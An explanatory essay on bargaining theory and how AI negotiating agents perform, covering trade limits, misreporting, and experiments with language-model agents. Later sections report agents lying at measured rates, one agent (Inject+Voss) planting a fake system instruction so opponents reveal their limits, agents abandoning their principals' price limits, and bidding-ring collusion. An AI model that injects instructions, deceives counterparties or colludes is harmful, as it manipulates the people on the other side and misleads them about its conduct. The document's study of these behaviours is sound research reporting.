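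v − (1 − F_B(v))/f_B(v) − c − F_S(c)/f_S(c)

The lower-case f's are probability densities. The first fraction accounts for the gain that the rule must leave to buyers with higher values so that they don't pretend to have value v. The second does the same for sellers with lower costs. In the uniform case the expression reduces to 2(v − c) − 1, so the average gap between value and cost must be at least 1/2, but across all worthwhile sales it is only 1/3. The least wasteful way to raise the average is to drop the sales with the smallest gaps, and dropping those with gaps below 1/4 raises it to exactly 1/2.

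Myerson and Satterthwaite write that this limit holds "no matter what the rules of their bargaining game might be", so it covers ten rounds of offers or a long chat between two language models, provided that each side can walk away and plays a best reply to the other. The halfway rule may also fall short of 84 percent, which is only a ceiling. It has other equilibria, including one in which every printer bids 0, every wholesaler asks for 1 and nobody trades.

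A posted price of 1/2 does slightly worse. The sale goes ahead if the value is above 1/2 and the cost is below it. This happens a quarter of the time, with an average gain of 1/2, so the expected gain is 1/8, or 75 percent of the full surplus. The actual paper sale would fail, because the wholesaler's cost of 60 is above the price of 50. But neither agent has to make assumptions about the other. Liu and colleagues recount a 1987 result by Hagerty and Rogerson that, under some technical conditions, only fixed prices, or lotteries over them, are truthful whatever the opponent does, never leave either agent worse off, and pass all of the buyer's money to the seller. For agents that cannot predict each other, requiring strict truthfulness therefore loses a further nine percentage points of the surplus here.

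The table also includes a marketplace run by a profit-maximizing broker. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that this broker would offer the seller v − 1/2 and charge the buyer c + 1/2.

| Rule | Sale goes ahead if | Expected surplus | Share of 1/6 | Outside money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | v > c | 1/6 | 100% | Organiser pays 1/6 |
| Halfway rule, best equilibrium | v ≥ c + 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% | None |
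| Posted price of 1/2 | v > 1/2 > c | 1/8 | 75% | None |
| Profit-seeking broker | v ≥ c + 1/2 | 1/12 | 50% | Broker keeps 1/24 |

The loss can be larger with other distributions. Liu and colleagues prove that the best self-financing rule always secures at least half of the full surplus, and that in some cases it secures hardly more than half. Earlier work had shown only that the worst case lay between 32 and 74 percent. The best rule depends on both distributions, which the designer of an open market may not know. Simpler rules need less information. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, shows that a fixed price can secure half of the surplus if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. Under another simple rule, a coin toss decides which side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. This rule also earns 1/8 in the uniform case, but in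 general its proven guarantee is only about 37 percent of the full surplus.

### Lying to an arbiter

An agent may misreport its principal's attitude to risk as well as its price limit. Suppose the two sides submit their preferences to an arbiter, which picks the Nash solution, the deal with the largest product of gains. The arbiter needs to know how each side feels about risk. A risk-averse principal prefers a certain 50 to an even chance of 100 or nothing, and the Nash solution gives such a principal less than it would give a risk-neutral one.

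*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) works through an example in which the European Union and a country that wants to join negotiate a tariff t between 0 and 1. The country wants a high tariff and the Union a low one. Each can claim to be risk-neutral, with a gain of t for the country or 1 − t for the Union, or risk-averse, with a gain equal to the square root of that figure. The table shows the tariff the arbiter chooses.

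| | Union claims to be risk-neutral | Union claims to be risk-averse |
|---|---|---|
| Country claims to be risk-neutral | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Country claims to be risk-averse | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Whatever the other claims, the country gets a higher tariff by claiming to be risk-neutral, and the Union gets a lower one. Both therefore make that claim, and the tariff is 0.5 whatever their real attitudes to risk. *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) established more generally that claiming as little risk aversion as possible is a dominant strategy, and that two parties dividing a single good end up with equal shares. These lies waste nothing, but they prevent the arbiter from taking account of a difference in risk aversion that the Nash solution is supposed to reflect.

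With several goods, lying can reduce the total surplus. In the earlier example, two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. Agent 1 values A at 2 per unit and B at 1, while agent 2 values A at 1 and B at 2. The Nash solution gives each agent all of the good it prefers, so each gains 200. If agent 1 tells the arbiter that B is worth 3 per unit to it, and agent 2 is honest, the arbiter gives agent 1 all of A and about 17 units of B. Agent 1's real gain rises to 217, agent 2's falls to 167, and the total falls from 400 to 383.

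When both agents can misreport their preferences, neither has a dominant strategy. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) finds that the outcome after both have lied may not even be Pareto optimal. But if two traders both report a fixed value per unit of each good, every equilibrium gives them essentially the same goods as a competitive market would. A protocol can therefore limit the damage from lying by accepting only reports of that form.

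### Hidden, phantom and decoy tasks

Carriers that swap jobs can lie about which jobs they have. Zlotkin and Rosenschein studied agents that each start with a list of tasks and can redistribute them but not pay each other. Every agent can calculate the cost of any set of tasks, but each knows only its own list. An agent can hide a task, claim a *phantom* task that doesn't exist, or claim a *decoy*, an invented task that it could create if asked to show it.

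Suppose two carriers, Ash and Birch, each have parcels for the same two villages. The round trip from the depot is 16 km to the northern village and 24 km to the southern one, so each carrier would drive 40 km without a deal. A simple protocol picks the division of jobs that gives the largest product of their savings and tosses a coin to break ties. Here one carrier goes north and saves 24 km, the other goes south and saves 16 km, and the coin decides who gets the shorter trip. Each drives 20 km on average.

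Ash now claims to have an extra parcel for a hamlet 5 km beyond the northern village. This raises the distance it says it would travel working alone to 50 km, and the northern trip becomes 26 km.

| Division | Ash's claimed saving | Birch's saving | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash north, Birch south | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| Ash south, Birch north | 26 | 14 | 364 |

The protocol now sends Ash north for certain. Ash drives 16 km because there is no parcel for the hamlet, and Birch, on the southern road, never finds out.

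A different protocol, the *all-or-nothing* deal, removes the incentive to lie. One carrier does every job, and a lottery decides which, with the odds set to give both the same expected saving. If both are honest, each has an even chance of driving 40 km, so each expects to drive 20 km. If Ash adds the phantom parcel, the jobs appear to take 50 km together and the total saving appears to be 40 km, or 20 km each. Ash must then bear an expected 30 of the 50 km, which gives it a 60 percent chance of doing the work. Its real trip is still 40 km, so it expects to drive 24 km, 4 km more than if it had been honest. There is also a 40 percent chance that Birch will do the work and ask for the phantom parcel. Hiding the southern parcel fails too. It cuts Ash's chance of doing the work to 20 percent, but if Birch is chosen, Ash must go south on its own, so it expects to drive 27.2 km.

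Whether an agent can gain by lying depends on how the costs of tasks combine. Costs are *concave* if adding a task to a list never raises the cost by more than adding it to only part of that list. This holds when roads branch out from a depot without forming loops. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that with concave costs and all-or-nothing deals, neither of two agents can gain by lying. Costs in the wider *subadditive* class meet a weaker condition: doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately. Zlotkin and Rosenschein find that in this class an agent can often gain by declaring decoy tasks, even if it doesn't fully know the other's tasks.

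Ash and Birch each run a snowplough from the same depot. Ash must reach a farm, which two 6 km roads connect to the depot, and Birch must reach a house 2 km along the southern road. If Ash is honest, one plough, chosen by lottery, can clear the southern road for both, and Ash expects to clear 5 km. Ash then invents a customer 1 km along the northern road. Ash's distance alone would still be 6 km, because it could take the northern road to the farm, but the joint distance rises from 6 to 7 km. This shifts the lottery odds in Ash's favour. If Ash loses the draw, it still has only 6 km to clear, so its expected distance falls to about 4.7 km.

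*Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains* extends the analysis from two agents to larger groups, which share the savings according to each member's average contribution. The table combines the results for both cases and covers only all-or-nothing deals.

| Lie | Subadditive costs | Concave costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden task | Never pays | Never pays |
| Phantom task | May pay, but others may discover it | Never pays between two agents |
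| Decoy task | Can pay | Never pays |

### Choices without money

Most joint decisions have less structure than a delivery round. Suppose five firms' agents each vote for a common delivery day, and a tie goes to the later day. Two prefer Monday, then Tuesday, then Wednesday. Two have the opposite order. The fifth prefers Tuesday, then Monday, then Wednesday. If all vote honestly, Monday and Wednesday get two votes each, and Wednesday wins the tie. The fifth agent would do better to vote for Monday, which would then win with three votes, because it prefers Monday to Wednesday.

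Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that if a voting rule without lotteries can select any of three or more outcomes, and agents may rank the outcomes in any order, the rule is truthful only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that one agent gets its favourite outcome whatever the others report. Another non-dictatorial rule of this kind might fix the case above, but it would give some agent a reason to lie in a different case.

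A protocol can get around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem if its designer knows something about the agents' preferences. If every firm likes a day less the further it is from its favourite, the protocol can choose the median favourite, which is Tuesday here. An agent that wants an earlier day can only move the median later by lying, and one that wants a later day can only move it earlier. VCG instead assumes that every agent values money in the same way. All-or-nothing deals use lotteries and assume that each carrier just wants to do less work. Without such knowledge, a general protocol for settling arbitrary disputes by voting cannot guarantee that voting truthfully is in every agent's interest.

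### What reduces the loss

In Rosenschein and Zlotkin's *Consenting Agents*, one designer at an imaginary standards meeting insists that agents must not be able to manipulate one another, while another cares most about the average gain. For a sale between two parties, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that these aims conflict. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) lists four goals that a designer could give up: exact efficiency, a balanced budget, voluntary participation and truthfulness. By the revelation principle, however, giving up truthfulness doesn't help. Aldridge's example of doing so, a posted price, is truthful and gives up efficiency instead.

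In a market with several buyers and sellers, a designer can get honest bids with very little loss of efficiency. Preston McAfee's 1992 *trade reduction* rule ranks buyers from the highest bid down and sellers from the lowest ask up, then pairs them off as long as the bid is at least the ask. Suppose four buyers bid 90, 80, 65 and 40, and four sellers ask for 50, 60, 62 and 70. Three pairs could trade. The rule first tests the midpoint of the fourth pair, 55, as a common price, but the third seller would refuse it. The rule therefore drops the third pair and uses its bid and ask as prices. The two remaining buyers pay 65 each, the two remaining sellers receive 62 each, and the organiser keeps 6. The dropped trade would have contributed only 3 of the possible 63 in total gains. Nobody who trades can change the price it faces, so honesty is a dominant strategy. But with one buyer and one seller,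 as in the paper sale, the rule would drop the only pair and no trade would happen.

Ordinary markets also become more efficient as the number of buyers and sellers grows, because a single trader then has little influence on the price and little reason to misstate its limit. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists a series of proofs of this. In one of them, Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams showed in 1994 that the share of possible gains that traders lose shrinks with the square of their number, so in a large enough market, doubling both sides cuts it to about a quarter. Aldridge describes a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder in which programs that bid at random, but never at a loss, traded almost as efficiently as people in a continuous market. That is encouraging for mixed populations of agents, but it requires many traders in the same good, and a pallet with a particular delivery date and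 payment terms may have only one seller. For goods that everyone shares, such as a common access road, the losses get worse as the group grows.

A subsidy restores efficiency for two parties, but someone has to fund it. In the uniform case the subsidy equals the whole surplus, so an organiser would spend 1/6 to raise the firms' joint surplus from 9/64 to 1/6, a gain of only 5/192. The organiser cannot recover the money through an entry fee without driving some firms away. A commercial platform is more likely to act as the broker in the earlier table and block sales to raise its own profit.

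Binding commitments offer a better route, if the firms sign before they know their valuations. Myerson and Satterthwaite credit d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet with efficient, self-financing rules that some participants would want to leave once they learn their own position. In the uniform case, such a contract could have the firms trade whenever v > c and have the printer pay the wholesaler

1/4 + (v² − c²)/2

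whether or not they trade. Honest reporting is then each side's best choice on average, and each firm expects to gain 1/12 per encounter, so together they get the full 1/6. But in the paper sale the wholesaler would receive only 47.5 for paper that cost it 60. A printer with a value below about 41 would also expect to lose by taking part. Two firms that trade every week might accept this, since the losses even out, while strangers who meet once and already know their limits would not. The contract also depends on the assumed distribution, which a posted price does not.

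Checking claims afterwards works best against lies about facts. *Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains* points out that a severe enough penalty makes honesty the best strategy, because others may discover a phantom task. Under the protocol that divided the villages, Ash saved an expected 4 km by inventing a parcel. If Birch checks one claim in ten, the penalty must be equivalent to more than 40 km of driving to deter this lie. The check won't expose a decoy task, because Ash can produce the customer.

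A price limit is harder to audit than a parcel, but checking one side's limit can be enough. If an auditor could confirm the wholesaler's cost of 60, the protocol could offer the paper to the printer at 60, and every worthwhile sale would go ahead. The wholesaler would gain nothing, though, and adding any margin for it would again block some sales. The printer's value is harder to confirm because it depends on what the firm would have done without the paper, which no invoice records.

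Greater intelligence does not remove these limits, because the theorems already assume agents that reason perfectly. A more capable agent may estimate the other side's limit more closely, and if the estimates are precise enough that the two ranges no longer overlap, a fixed price is enough for efficient trade. But the other side's agent can also get better at hiding its limit. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that even the strongest agents left some gains unrealised, and cites Myerson and Satterthwaite's result as context. Ordinary mistakes could also account for some of that shortfall.

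Two honest agents can exceed the 84 percent ceiling, which applies only to agents that pursue their own gain. Under the halfway rule, an honest pair gains the full 1/6 in expectation, or 1/12 each. If only the wholesaler's agent is honest, the printer's agent does best by bidding two thirds of its value, and the wholesaler's expected gain drops to 1/27.

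## Do AI agents behave as the theory assumes?

The 84 percent ceiling applies to agents that know exactly what a deal is worth to their principals, draw correct conclusions from the other side's offers and always choose the move with the highest expected gain. Nobody builds language models to meet these conditions, so only experiments can show how closely their bargaining matches the theory.

### Trading two goods

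Albayaydh and Zhao used the earlier division of goods A and B, in which agent 1 values A twice as highly as B and agent 2 does the reverse. They tested two models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout. Each model bargained with a copy of itself 30 times under each of three conditions. In the first, the agents talked freely. In the second, they had to take turns and use fixed message types. In the third, the researchers' message-checking layer also sent back any message that broke a rule and flagged legal but odd ones, such as an offer worse for the sender than its previous one.

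| Model | Condition | Deals in 30 trials | Average efficiency of deals | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free talk | 27 | 0.753 | 0.102 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed messages | 30 | 0.758 | 0.152 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed and checked | 30 | 0.782 | 0.083 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free talk | 28 | 0.761 | 0.093 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed messages | 30 | 0.835 | 0.066 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed and checked | 30 | 0.828 | 0.058 |

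The efficiency scores look respectable, but the scale flatters them. If agent 1 gets a units of A and b units of B, the two agents' total is

2a + b + (100 − a) + 2(100 − b) = 300 + a − b

and the efficiency is that total divided by 400. Even the worst division scores 0.5. An even split scores 0.75, and so does giving everything to one agent. In free talk, both models scored barely above 0.75, so they made almost no use of the difference in their tastes. At 0.835, Llama 4 Scout's agents had made the equivalent of about a third of the fifty worthwhile swaps. (The trials varied the exact values, so these conversions are approximate.)

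Fixed message types therefore helped one model find better trades but not the other. Checking the messages hardly changed either model's average, but it made Llama 3.1 8B's results more consistent, cutting the standard deviation from 0.152 to 0.083. Albayaydh and Zhao consider this greater consistency their most robust finding because it appeared in both models, but Llama 4 Scout's drop from 0.066 to 0.058 could easily be due to chance with only 30 trials.

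The difference in completed deals is also smaller than it looks. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three conversations in which Llama 3.1 8B had apparently failed to agree. Two contained agreements that the scoring software missed because the agents had not written "accept" in the expected form. In the third, an agent had accepted its own counter-offer. The true agreement rate in free talk was therefore about 29 in 30. An earlier version of the scoring software had measured it as 70 percent. Fixed formats still have a practical advantage, since an agreement that software can't recognise is of little use in automated trade.

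### Bidding when honesty is best

Albayaydh and Zhao gave three agents the values from the pallet example, 40, 65 and 90, in a sealed-bid second-price auction. In this kind of auction, a rational agent with a value of 90 bids 90. With both Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.1 8B, the item went efficiently to the agent with the highest value in all 30 trials. That agent bid exactly 90 every time with Llama 4 Scout. With Llama 3.1 8B, it bid 90 once, and its other bids ranged from 75 to 100.

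Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a truthful rule does not by itself make agents truthful, and that a firm that swaps one model for another could change how its agent bids without noticing. Recording only who won would have shown no difference between the two models.

But the errors cost the winner nothing in this auction, because any bid above 65 wins. If the highest rival bid were instead equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, an agent that bid e above or below its true value would lose e²/200 on average, since it loses only when the rival's bid falls between its own bid and its true value, and then by at most e. Llama 3.1 8B's winning bids averaged 0.93 below the true value, with a standard deviation of 5.43, which gives an expected loss of about 0.15 on an item worth 90. "Truthful in 1 trial of 30" is correct, but it makes the model sound much worse at this auction than it is.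 Small mistakes lose little under this rule, which supports the first school, though its proofs do not cover this.

In a third task, three agents had to divide five jobs, each knowing only its own costs, and all three had to accept the same one of 243 possible assignments within six rounds. They agreed in one of 24 trials, and that agreement scored only 52.2 percent for efficiency. Albayaydh and Zhao suspect that unanimous agreement in a strict message format was too hard for so small a model, but they could not check because they had not saved the conversations. A programming gap would also have given the agents the same instructions under every condition, and the researchers ran out of computing quota before testing the other two conditions. The result is weak evidence about negotiation among three capable agents.

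Both models are small by current standards and come from one family. Albayaydh and Zhao had planned to pair different models but did not, so each model interacted only with copies of itself and the experiments don't show how heterogeneous agents behave with each other.

### An apparent fit with Rubinstein

Earlier work reached a more favourable conclusion. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargain over the price of a single item by alternating offers. Each agent wrote down its strategy before each message, and the software removed the strategy before passing the message on.

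When neither agent knew the other's limit, they traded in around 92 percent of cases. The price differed from the midpoint between cost and value by about 8.7 percent of the gap, which in the paper sale would be 2.6 either side of 75. These results are good for the principals. In theory, though, self-interested agents in the uniform example from the last section complete only 56 percent of the worthwhile sales, because each holds out for a better price. The agents in the experiment probably held out less than a rational bargainer would. The comparison is loose, since Gemini's agents had no probability distribution for the other side's limit, and Deng and colleagues note that no existing model matches their setting exactly.

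In a second set of trials, each agent knew the other's limit. Rubinstein's theory then predicts that the seller's share of the surplus depends only on the two discount factors. Deng and colleagues kept the buyer's value fixed, varied the seller's cost and found that the share stayed roughly constant. But any agent that habitually split the surplus in a fixed proportion would produce the same pattern. The researchers also estimated the discount factors from the prices, so the size of the share could not have contradicted the theory. To make an agent "impatient", they told it that it would settle for a slightly worse price, which comes close to dictating the outcome. The best evidence for the theory is that the seller, who moved first, gained an advantage nobody had mentioned in the instructions.

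More worryingly, agents in preparatory trials tended to compromise on their own limits, sometimes treating the minimum acceptable price as a target. This behaviour almost disappeared, but only after Deng and colleagues repeated in the instructions that the limit was absolute. The right to refuse a bad deal offers no protection if an agent gives up its own limit while bargaining. Gemini 1.0 Ultra is several generations old, and the researchers presented their results as a proof of concept.

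### Telling mistakes from missing information

When two language models bargain badly, it is hard to tell which one is at fault. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) solved this by replacing one side with a program whose price limit, urgency and toughness the researchers set. They put 13 language-model agents and three simple scripts that concede at fixed rates through the same 1,800 negotiations. In some negotiations no price suited both sides, so the right move was to leave.

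The program came in six versions, which differed in how strongly they reacted to the agent's recent moves and in whether the wording of their messages gave honest clues to their toughness. One version made erratic offers, and another applied pressure. If an agent did well against the version with honest clues but badly against one whose messages revealed little, it was presumably relying on the clues.

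A count of completed deals would miss most of what matters here, since it treats a printer's agent that pays 65 and one that pays 88 alike. Zhang and colleagues therefore score each agent on its share of the surplus, counting a missed deal as zero, and break the score down as follows:

share of surplus = rate of agreement × average share when it agrees

They also calculated the best possible strategy against the program and measured how far each agent fell short of it. To find out why, they first told the agent the correct probabilities for the other side's limit, urgency and toughness, given the offers so far, and then told it the actual values. In an invented example, an agent gains 10 on average without this information, 13 with the correct probabilities and 18 with the actual values, while the best strategy gains 20. The agent loses 3 by drawing the wrong conclusions from the offers,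 5 because some information is hidden, and 2 because it plays badly even when nothing is hidden.

The standard theory accounts only for the middle loss, and the other two are mistakes. A researcher who sees only that some worthwhile deals failed can easily confuse that loss with the mistakes, which is a problem when comparing language models with the Myerson–Satterthwaite limit. The method also has a weakness, because extra information in the instructions can confuse a model and make it do worse.

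The strongest models nearly always reached a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how much of the surplus they won, how well they used the clues, how accurately they estimated the other side and how reliably they kept to the rules. These rankings come from play against one fixed program designed to be readable, and they may not hold when a firm's agent meets opponents that were not designed that way.

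### Pairing models from different developers

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested heterogeneous agents. It began with 326 models and kept 13. Each had to walk away reliably when no deal could benefit both sides, and to complete a multi-issue deal without accepting less than its fallback. The results therefore describe models that had already passed a basic test of individual rationality.

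The models negotiated for up to six rounds over exercises from business-school courses, including a job offer, a licence and a price quote. In the competitive part, each model met every other one six times in each role. The researchers then estimated a skill level θ for each model. In simplified form, model i's expected share of the surplus against model j is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j))

Two equally skilled models get half each, and a skill gap of 0.4 gives the better model about 60 percent. The full version also corrects for who speaks first and for roles that start out stronger, so that skill reflects a model's tendency to win more than others would in the same position.

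When price was the only issue, OpenAI's GPT-5 clearly led, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 trailed. When they negotiated over several issues, the leading models performed too similarly to rank.

Zhu and colleagues also had each model negotiate a job offer with a copy of itself and measured how much of the possible surplus the pair achieved. For comparison, 23 pairs of business students averaged 0.874. The researchers then repeated the test with added software that tracks the other side's apparent preferences and plans each round.

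| Model | Model alone | With added software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 0.941 |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 | 0.962 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 0.895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |

Without the software, three models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4) did significantly better than the students, and several did significantly worse. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the stronger models when competing over several issues, yet two copies of it negotiating with each other left a fifth of the surplus unclaimed. Winning a large share and finding the best deal appear to be separate abilities, and theorems about rational agents assume that agents have both.

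The added software helped the weaker models most. With it, no model performed significantly worse than the students, and ERNIE 4.5 rose from twelfth place to seventh in the competitive negotiations over several issues. The software serves much the same purpose as the opponent models in ANAC's hand-written agents. A principal can evidently make up for some of a model's weakness by telling it to write down what the other side wants and plan before sending a message.

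The models also differed in honesty. Zhu and colleagues report lie rates, as assessed by a judge, of about 40 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, 34 percent for GPT-5.2 and 32 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rates for xAI's models were in the single digits or low double digits. The theory predicts that all self-interested agents will misstate their limits, but a marketplace that mixes these models contains some agents that lie often and some that seldom do.

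### When one side has the better model

Agents that share a protocol have the same moves available but can differ in how well they use them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured what this difference is worth in an office market for second-hand goods. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what price. Each employee received a $100 budget and an agent with personal instructions. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals in plain language, and nobody could intervene once trading had begun.

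Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting either Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants did not know which was which. People exchanged goods after only one of the runs, an all-Opus one, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

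Anthropic compared prices for the same item across runs and estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, while an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was only $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same two people as buyer and seller. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. A change in price only moves money between buyer and seller, but a missed deal may waste surplus.

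The people with the weaker model did not notice. On a scale where 4 is fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the result of the Opus run and 11 preferred that of the Haiku run, a split that could easily be due to chance. People can usually tell whether a deal is worse than no deal, but they can't see what price a better agent would have got. If this holds in commercial markets, customers won't abandon weak agents quickly enough to close the gap.

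Telling an agent to bargain hard had no measurable effect on price. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which explained almost all of the difference. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics did not pay significantly less.

The participants were volunteers from one company who traded on friendly terms, and both models came from one developer. Rival firms would have stronger reasons to exploit a weak agent, so the gap might be wider in ordinary trade.

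### An agent that does not know what its principal wants

Every proof so far takes a valuation as given. When a person delegates a purchase, the agent has to infer the valuation from whatever the person mentions about their tastes and circumstances. In Project Deal, where the interviews lasted under ten minutes, one participant's agent bought the same model of snowboard that the participant already owned. The agent had judged the participant's taste correctly but didn't know about the first board, which made a second one nearly worthless.

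Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how much agents miss about the preferences of the people they represent. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Each person also ranked ten books, and this ranking agreed with their agent's on 61 percent of the pairs of books, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for so short a conversation, and it found that the agents traded well. The market fell short mainly because of what the agents did not know about people's preferences.

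A simple calculation shows how much harm a 61 percent match can cause. Suppose two colleagues each have a book, and each is equally likely to prefer either book. Their agents swap the books only if both judge that their own person would gain. Each agent is right 61 percent of the time, independently of the other.

| What the two people would really like | Chance that the agents swap | Share of all swaps made |
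|---|---|---|
| Both want to swap | 37% | 37% |
| Only one wants to | 24% | 48% |
| Neither wants to | 15% | 15% |

If the agents knew people's preferences perfectly, every swap would leave both people better off. Here, 63 percent of the swaps leave at least one person worse off, although both agents were honest and neither accepted a deal it thought was bad. Real losses would probably be smaller, because an agent is more likely to get strong preferences right than weak ones, and a larger market offers more books to choose from.

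None of the three schools can prevent this kind of loss. A truthful rule gives an agent a reason to report the valuation it believes, even when that valuation is wrong. The right to refuse a bad offer helps less when the agent can't recognise one, and a binding contract only makes the mistake harder to undo. The problem is milder for a firm that can state its limit as a number, as the printer can with its 90. It returns once the deal includes delivery dates or quality, because few firms have worked out what these are worth to them.

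Anthropic also re-ran each of these book markets dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the choice of model affected the outcome more than the instructions did.

### Warm words and planted instructions

A competition among prompts seems to contradict that finding. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people to write instructions for a negotiating agent, then had every agent negotiate with every other over a chair, a lease and a job offer. The researchers scored each agent on the value it claimed, the value the pair created, how satisfied the other side was and how few turns it needed. The first analysis covered about 120,000 negotiations, and the version published in 2026 covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

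All the agents in the competition ran on GPT-4o-mini, so only their instructions could make a difference. Vaccaro and colleagues chose that model partly because in pilot tests it followed instructions more faithfully than the alternatives. The participants also had several practice rounds to refine their prompts, whereas Anthropic's volunteers mentioned their preferred style in passing. Careful instructions can evidently matter a good deal, at least for a model that follows them closely, but the competition does not show that they would outweigh a difference between models.

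The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each set of instructions for warmth and for dominance. Warm (friendly and sympathetic) agents reached deals significantly more often than cold agents but took a smaller share of each deal. In the lease and job negotiations, the extra deals more than made up for the smaller shares. To use invented figures again, an agent that closes 80 percent of its negotiations and gains 45 from each deal averages 36 per negotiation, while one that closes half and gains 60 from each deal averages 30. Dominant agents took a larger share of the deals they made but created less value in total.

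MIT Sloan's summary, that warm agents consistently outperform ruthless ones, leaves out that warm agents get a smaller share of each completed deal. Friendly words change no payoff, so they should make no difference to a rational opponent. If tone alone decides whether an agent accepts a given price, the agent isn't maximising its principal's gain. But the evidence doesn't isolate tone, because it is a correlation across prompts that also differed in many other ways. One agent instructed to use "ruthless tactics" did badly because others kept walking away from it, but an agent like that probably makes worse offers as well as ruder ones, and refusing a bad offer is rational.

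The overall winner, NegoMate, used a tactic that has no counterpart in the older theory. It had instructions to reason step by step before it negotiated, working out its goals, what each issue was worth and when to walk away. It reached agreement in 81 percent of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile or higher for value claimed, value created and the other side's satisfaction. The standard model assumes that every agent has already done this thinking, so in that model such instructions could not improve an agent's results.

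The agent that claimed the most value, Inject+Voss, sent its opponent a message formatted as a system instruction, asking it to list its opening, middle and final offers and assuring it that the answer would stay hidden. Opponents often complied, and the agent then pressed for the terms they had revealed. It ranked in the bottom 4 percent of the field on opponents' satisfaction ratings. Agents in Myerson and Satterthwaite's model lose surplus because each guards its private information. An agent that reveals its limit when asked in the right format loses the protection of that privacy, and the protocol's incentives do not account for this.

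### How far newer models close the gap

Recent models handle the arithmetic of a negotiation better. Two copies of GPT-4.1 found 80.5 percent of the surplus in PieArena's job negotiation, and two copies of the later GPT-5 found 96 percent. But a later release doesn't guarantee a better result, since Claude Opus 4.5 came out after GPT-5 and found much less of the surplus when it negotiated with a copy of itself. PieArena's strongest models all date from 2025, so its scores probably understate what the best current models can do.

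Becoming more like the agents in the theorems also has both benefits and drawbacks. A model that always finds its best reply will defect in a one-off prisoner's dilemma and hold out for a better price against an unknown opponent. Gemini 1.0 Ultra's agents may have traded so often partly because they were not very good at pursuing their own interests. As models improve, the losses from confusion should shrink, but the losses from private information may grow towards the level that Myerson and Satterthwaite derived. A protocol that relies on current models' willingness to cooperate could therefore perform worse after an upgrade.

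Improvements in the best models do not make agents equal either, because firms will go on using models of different price and quality. The outcome of a negotiation over price depends on the difference between the two sides. PieArena's added software narrowed that difference in negotiations over several issues, so it is a cheap remedy worth trying for a firm that cannot afford the best model.

Better reasoning helps an agent least when it lacks information about its principal. A stronger model may ask better questions in five minutes, but it can't deduce that the principal already has a snowboard in the garage. The principal has to tell the agent or let it search their records, and an agent with access to those records also has more private information it could reveal.

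## Collusion and false identities

As agents get better at serving their principals, some will find that they can get better results by colluding with a rival or by entering the same market under two names. Truthful rules do not prevent either tactic, because their proofs cover only an agent acting alone under one name.

### A ring in the pallet auction

In the earlier second-price auction, the pallet is worth 40, 65 and 90 to three firms. The printing firm, which values it at 90, can pay the firm that values it at 65 to stay out. The price then falls from 65 to 40, and the two firms share the 25 saved. Economists call such a group a *bidding ring*. The outcome is still efficient because the pallet goes to the firm that values it most, but the wholesaler loses 25.

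Suppose the printing firm pays the other firm 12 not to bid. The other firm could take the money and bid anyway, but the printing firm's agent is still bidding 90. To win, the other firm would have to bid more than 90, pay 90 and lose 25. It cannot gain by breaking its promise, so the ring needs no contract or threat to enforce the agreement.

In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, the other firm has a strong reason to cheat. The printing firm's agent can save money only by lowering its bid from about 65 to some smaller figure b, a saving of 65 − b. But the other firm could then bid slightly more than b and gain almost 65 − b. A bribe large enough to prevent this would use up the printing firm's entire saving.

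Robinson (1985) showed in *Collusion and the Choice of Auction* that cartels are stable in open ascending auctions but not in sealed first-price ones, which may help explain why sellers so often choose the sealed format. This is awkward for the first school, because the ascending auction is the format in which bidders most easily recognise that bidding honestly is in their interest.

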